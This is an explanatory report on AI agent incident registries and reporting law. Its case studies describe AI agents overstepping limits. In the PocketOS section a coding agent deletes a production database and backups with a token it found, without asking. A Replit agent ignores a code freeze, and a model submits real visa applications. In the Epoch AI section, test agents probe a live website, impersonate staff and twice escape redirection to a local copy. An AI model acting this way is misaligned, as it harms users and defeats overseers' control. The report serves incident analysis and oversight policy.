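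*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records of AI agents and other autonomous systems that failed, or that researchers showed could fail. It covers events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including other databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each record needs a link and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The quotation proves that someone made a claim, but not that the claim is true.

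The registry's main fields concern how the agent failed:

| Field | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure class | How did the event come to light? | An attack or attempt in real use, a safety failure with no attacker, a weakness reported by its finder, a research demonstration |
| Real harm | Did anyone suffer a consequence? | Yes or no |
| Causal role | Who or what acted? | The agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or the source only drew out a response |
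| Autonomy | How independently did the system act in this event? | Assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous |
| Attack surface | What kind of system was it? | 12 kinds, such as coding agent or browser agent |
| Trigger | What set the failure off? | Eight families, such as hidden instructions or autonomous action with no attacker |
| Guardrails | Which controls does the source mention? | 11 kinds, none or unknown |

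Older databases cover a wider range of harms than the new registry. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by incident and offers optional labels for autonomy and causes. The OECD's monitor clusters news stories and labels their harm, severity and location. AIAAIC is compiled by hand and also includes controversies about AI and algorithms. When Kumar and colleagues compared the three, none required a full set of fields on how an agent failed. The new registry requires these fields but excludes deepfakes, biased decisions and disputes over training data.

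MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models sort the AI Incident Database's reports into five sets of categories. MIT ran a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers, because nobody checks each label by hand. An error in a news story can therefore pass into the database and then into the tracker's statistics.

### What the counts can't show

Someone suffered real harm in 184 (38%) of the registry's 487 records. The registry contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of using an agent, and the 38% figure also depends on what people publish. A generative AI system acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the 75 records from one security researcher's website, none of which involved real harm.

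The same problem arises when we use the registry to judge whether requiring a person's approval prevents harm. The table below regroups the registry's counts for the 336 records. "Events in use" combines attacks in real use with safety failures, and the last column combines research demonstrations with weaknesses that their finders reported.

| Autonomy | Harmful, all records | Harmful, events in use | Harmful, demonstrations and reported weaknesses |
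|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Requiring approval may well make agents safer, but these records can't show that it does. The second column seems to show a large benefit because almost all the records of copilots that need approval come from researchers who found a weakness before it hurt anyone. The registry has only two events from actual use of these copilots, and both caused harm.

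They are more useful for finding gaps in tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a security test for AI agents, an attacker plants instructions in the text a tool returns. The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused harm, and a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would test for none of the 92.

The person's part in a failure is harder to find in the registry. Each record has a single causal role, so an interaction failure must be classified as either the agent's action or a person's action on its output. Kumar and colleagues marked the role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. The sources for 390 records don't show whether the controls worked, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in every record.

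One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so this process didn't measure how often independent readers would agree. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They plan a correction process independent of the company, but it wasn't running when they closed the catalogue.

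### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, is the closest thing to a first-hand account.

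The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem, without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that also worked on the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that Railway let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage.

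Accounts of the PocketOS deletion differ on basic facts. The AI Incident Database report dates it to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane posted that day that it had happened "yesterday", so it was probably the 24th. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that months of data were lost, while *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the data was eventually recovered.

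The stated cause also varies. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the cause as a misinterpreted task. In the terms Ezell and colleagues use for agents, that would be an error of understanding, whereas the news report describes an error of decision.

Coded with the registry's fields, the event would probably look like this:

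| Field | Likely value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure class | Safety failure | No account mentions an attacker |
| Real harm | Yes | PocketOS and its customers had a 30-hour outage |
| Causal role | The agent acted | It sent the command |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | It acted without approval, but within a task that a person had given it |
| Attack surface | Coding agent | It was Cursor |
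| Trigger | Autonomous action with no attacker | It responded to a login problem |
| Guardrails | Written safety rules | The agent later listed rules it had broken |

Most of these values also fit an event in July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The registry codes that agent as semi-autonomous too. But the human role differed between the two events. In the Replit case, someone had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, so the obvious remedy is a freeze that the software enforces. At PocketOS, staff reportedly hadn't realised what the token allowed, which suggests giving tokens narrower permissions and showing more clearly what each one can do.

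The PocketOS deletion was probably an interaction failure. The agent would have done no damage if it had stopped to ask, or if its token had worked only on the test copy. Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model. That is reasonable, but he may not be impartial, because he founded a company that had to explain the outage to its customers.

The available accounts leave most of the human side unknown:

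- what instruction the agent received, and who wrote it
- who created the token, and what Railway's website told that person about its powers
- whether Cursor could have asked for approval, and whether someone had turned this off
- whether anyone was watching, and what appeared on their screen
- who knew that the backups were on the same volume

### The agent's confession

According to Crane's post, when someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated. That list is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a language model produces an answer that fits the conversation so far. A list of broken rules would fit a demand to explain the deletion whether or not those rules influenced the decision.

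An investigator can still check the rules cited in the confession against the written instructions the agent received. The transcript would show whether those instructions were still in the text the model was working from at the time of the deletion. Rerunning the agent many times from just before the deletion, with and without each rule, could then show whether the rules had any effect.

### Why aviation collects near misses

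In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, whose analysts remove names and publish the lessons. The FAA pays for the system but may not use the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for most unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. NASA runs the system because it has no power over pilots' licences. The FAA had tried running a similar programme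 itself, but pilots didn't trust their regulator with reports of their own mistakes.

Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The people involved are alive to describe them, have less to fear from doing so, and can supply evidence that recorders usually miss, such as what a pilot was looking at and why a wrong reading seemed right. Their memories may be faulty or self-serving, and because reporting is voluntary, ASRS data can't be used to estimate how often anything happens, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

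### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The FAA can protect pilots who report mistakes because it controls the penalty they fear most, the loss of their licence. A programmer who gives an agent too much access has no licence to lose but may fear dismissal or a lawsuit, and no AI regulator can waive either. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, but it would not cover a PocketOS engineer who reported a token with too many permissions.

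There is also no obvious neutral host. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior official at the Department of War in charge of designing a federal reporting channel. These steps may produce more reports of serious incidents. But companies are unlikely to report embarrassing near misses as candidly as pilots report theirs to NASA, because the government can act against the companies.

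Removing names also works less well when only a few companies build the most advanced models, because anyone in the industry might recognize the developer from a report of a new model breaking out of a test. An agent may also act for hours with nobody watching, whereas a pilot is usually in the cockpit when something goes wrong.

These conditions are easier to meet among organisations that use agents, because there are many such organisations and small failures are probably frequent. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on agents and on open models, which anyone can download and run. It cites a University of Toronto experiment in which open models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. When someone runs a model on their own machine, its developer has no logs, so any report has to come from the user or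 the victim.

### When both sides publish

In October 2026, AI agents that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs was testing for misbehaviour attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, without reaching any private data. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November.

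Neely (2026) summarises the two accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that didn't exist, looked for hidden pages and tried to send commands to its database. Trajectory then twice redirected them to a local copy of the site, but each time they recognised it as a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it.

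With two reports, an investigator can check one record against the other. The website's server can log every request, and the tester's transcripts can contain the agents' reasoning, which the server can't log. Neely doesn't report whether anyone compared the server's log with the transcripts.

Trajectory's report also disclosed a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, a kind of detail missing from OpenAI's account of who let its tests continue in June. Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but publishing on the same day also suggests coordination. Coordination can help two organisations correct errors, but it can also lead them to settle on a shared version of events.

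No law required either of the paired reports. Such pairs depend on a victim that notices the attack, understands it and is willing to write about it. Epoch is unusually well placed to do this, unlike, say, a car rental company that lost its bookings. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

### Logging and incident reports in the EU

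The EU's AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or policing (listed in the Act's Annex III), and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The provider develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer uses it. Four provisions matter most here:

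- **Article 12:** The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19:** The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Article 26(6):** The deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls.
- **Article 73:** The provider must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes before it informs the authority.

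Six months is much longer than the 30 days after which some agent transcripts disappear. In October, a six-month log would still have covered the visa applications from May, which would have been gone from a 30-day log.

The first three duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late.

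The date for Article 73 is less clear. An online edition of the Act, *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. Both answers make sense because Article 73 itself was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were. In practice, providers don't have to report under Article 73 until the later dates. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) offers a draft reporting template.

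Many systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. A provider that put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

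Industrial robots and other machinery are now handled separately, through machinery law. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect Articles 12, 19 and 73, among others. The list doesn't include Article 26, so a factory that uses such a machine may have no matching duty to keep the machine's logs.

The Act leaves most details of logging to standards. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, in 2025. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The rest, including any for logging, were still in development.

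Separate rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU, but don't require an independent investigation. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual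 revenue.

California's narrow definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below this threshold, although it involved about 700 agents attacking another company. A system with a threshold this high will collect few near misses.

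The two states' deadlines also affect what a developer can report and preserve. Within 72 hours, it may know little more than that something went wrong, but it can still save short-lived evidence such as the text in a server's memory. After 15 days it can explain more, but some of that evidence may be gone. Neither law requires the developer to attach its logs. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

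### Whether any rule covers what the person saw

The table compares the rules with the five kinds of record. For the two states, it shows what a report must contain, because their rules cover reporting rather than logging.

| Kind of record | EU logs, general rule | EU logs, remote biometric identification | California and New York reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Only events relevant to risk or monitoring | Start and end times of each use | A short description |
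| The machine | Automatic event logs | The database searched and the input that led to a match | A short description |
| The displays | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| The person | Not specified | Who checked the result | Not specified |
| Authority | Not specified | Who checked the result | Not specified |

None of them expressly requires a record of what the person saw. The special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a police watchlist, comes closest. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. If both confirm a false match, the required log won't show an investigator how clear a photograph they saw or how long they looked at it.

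The PocketOS deletion would fall outside all these rules, because a coding agent for car rental software isn't high-risk by default and nobody died. PocketOS's customers depend on whatever records the company, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway chose to keep.

The European logging standard could still close part of the gap for high-risk systems. When a person has to approve or check a result, it could require systems to log the same details of the approval screen that would help with software agents, such as its content and timing. This would not require a camera or a record of where the person was looking.
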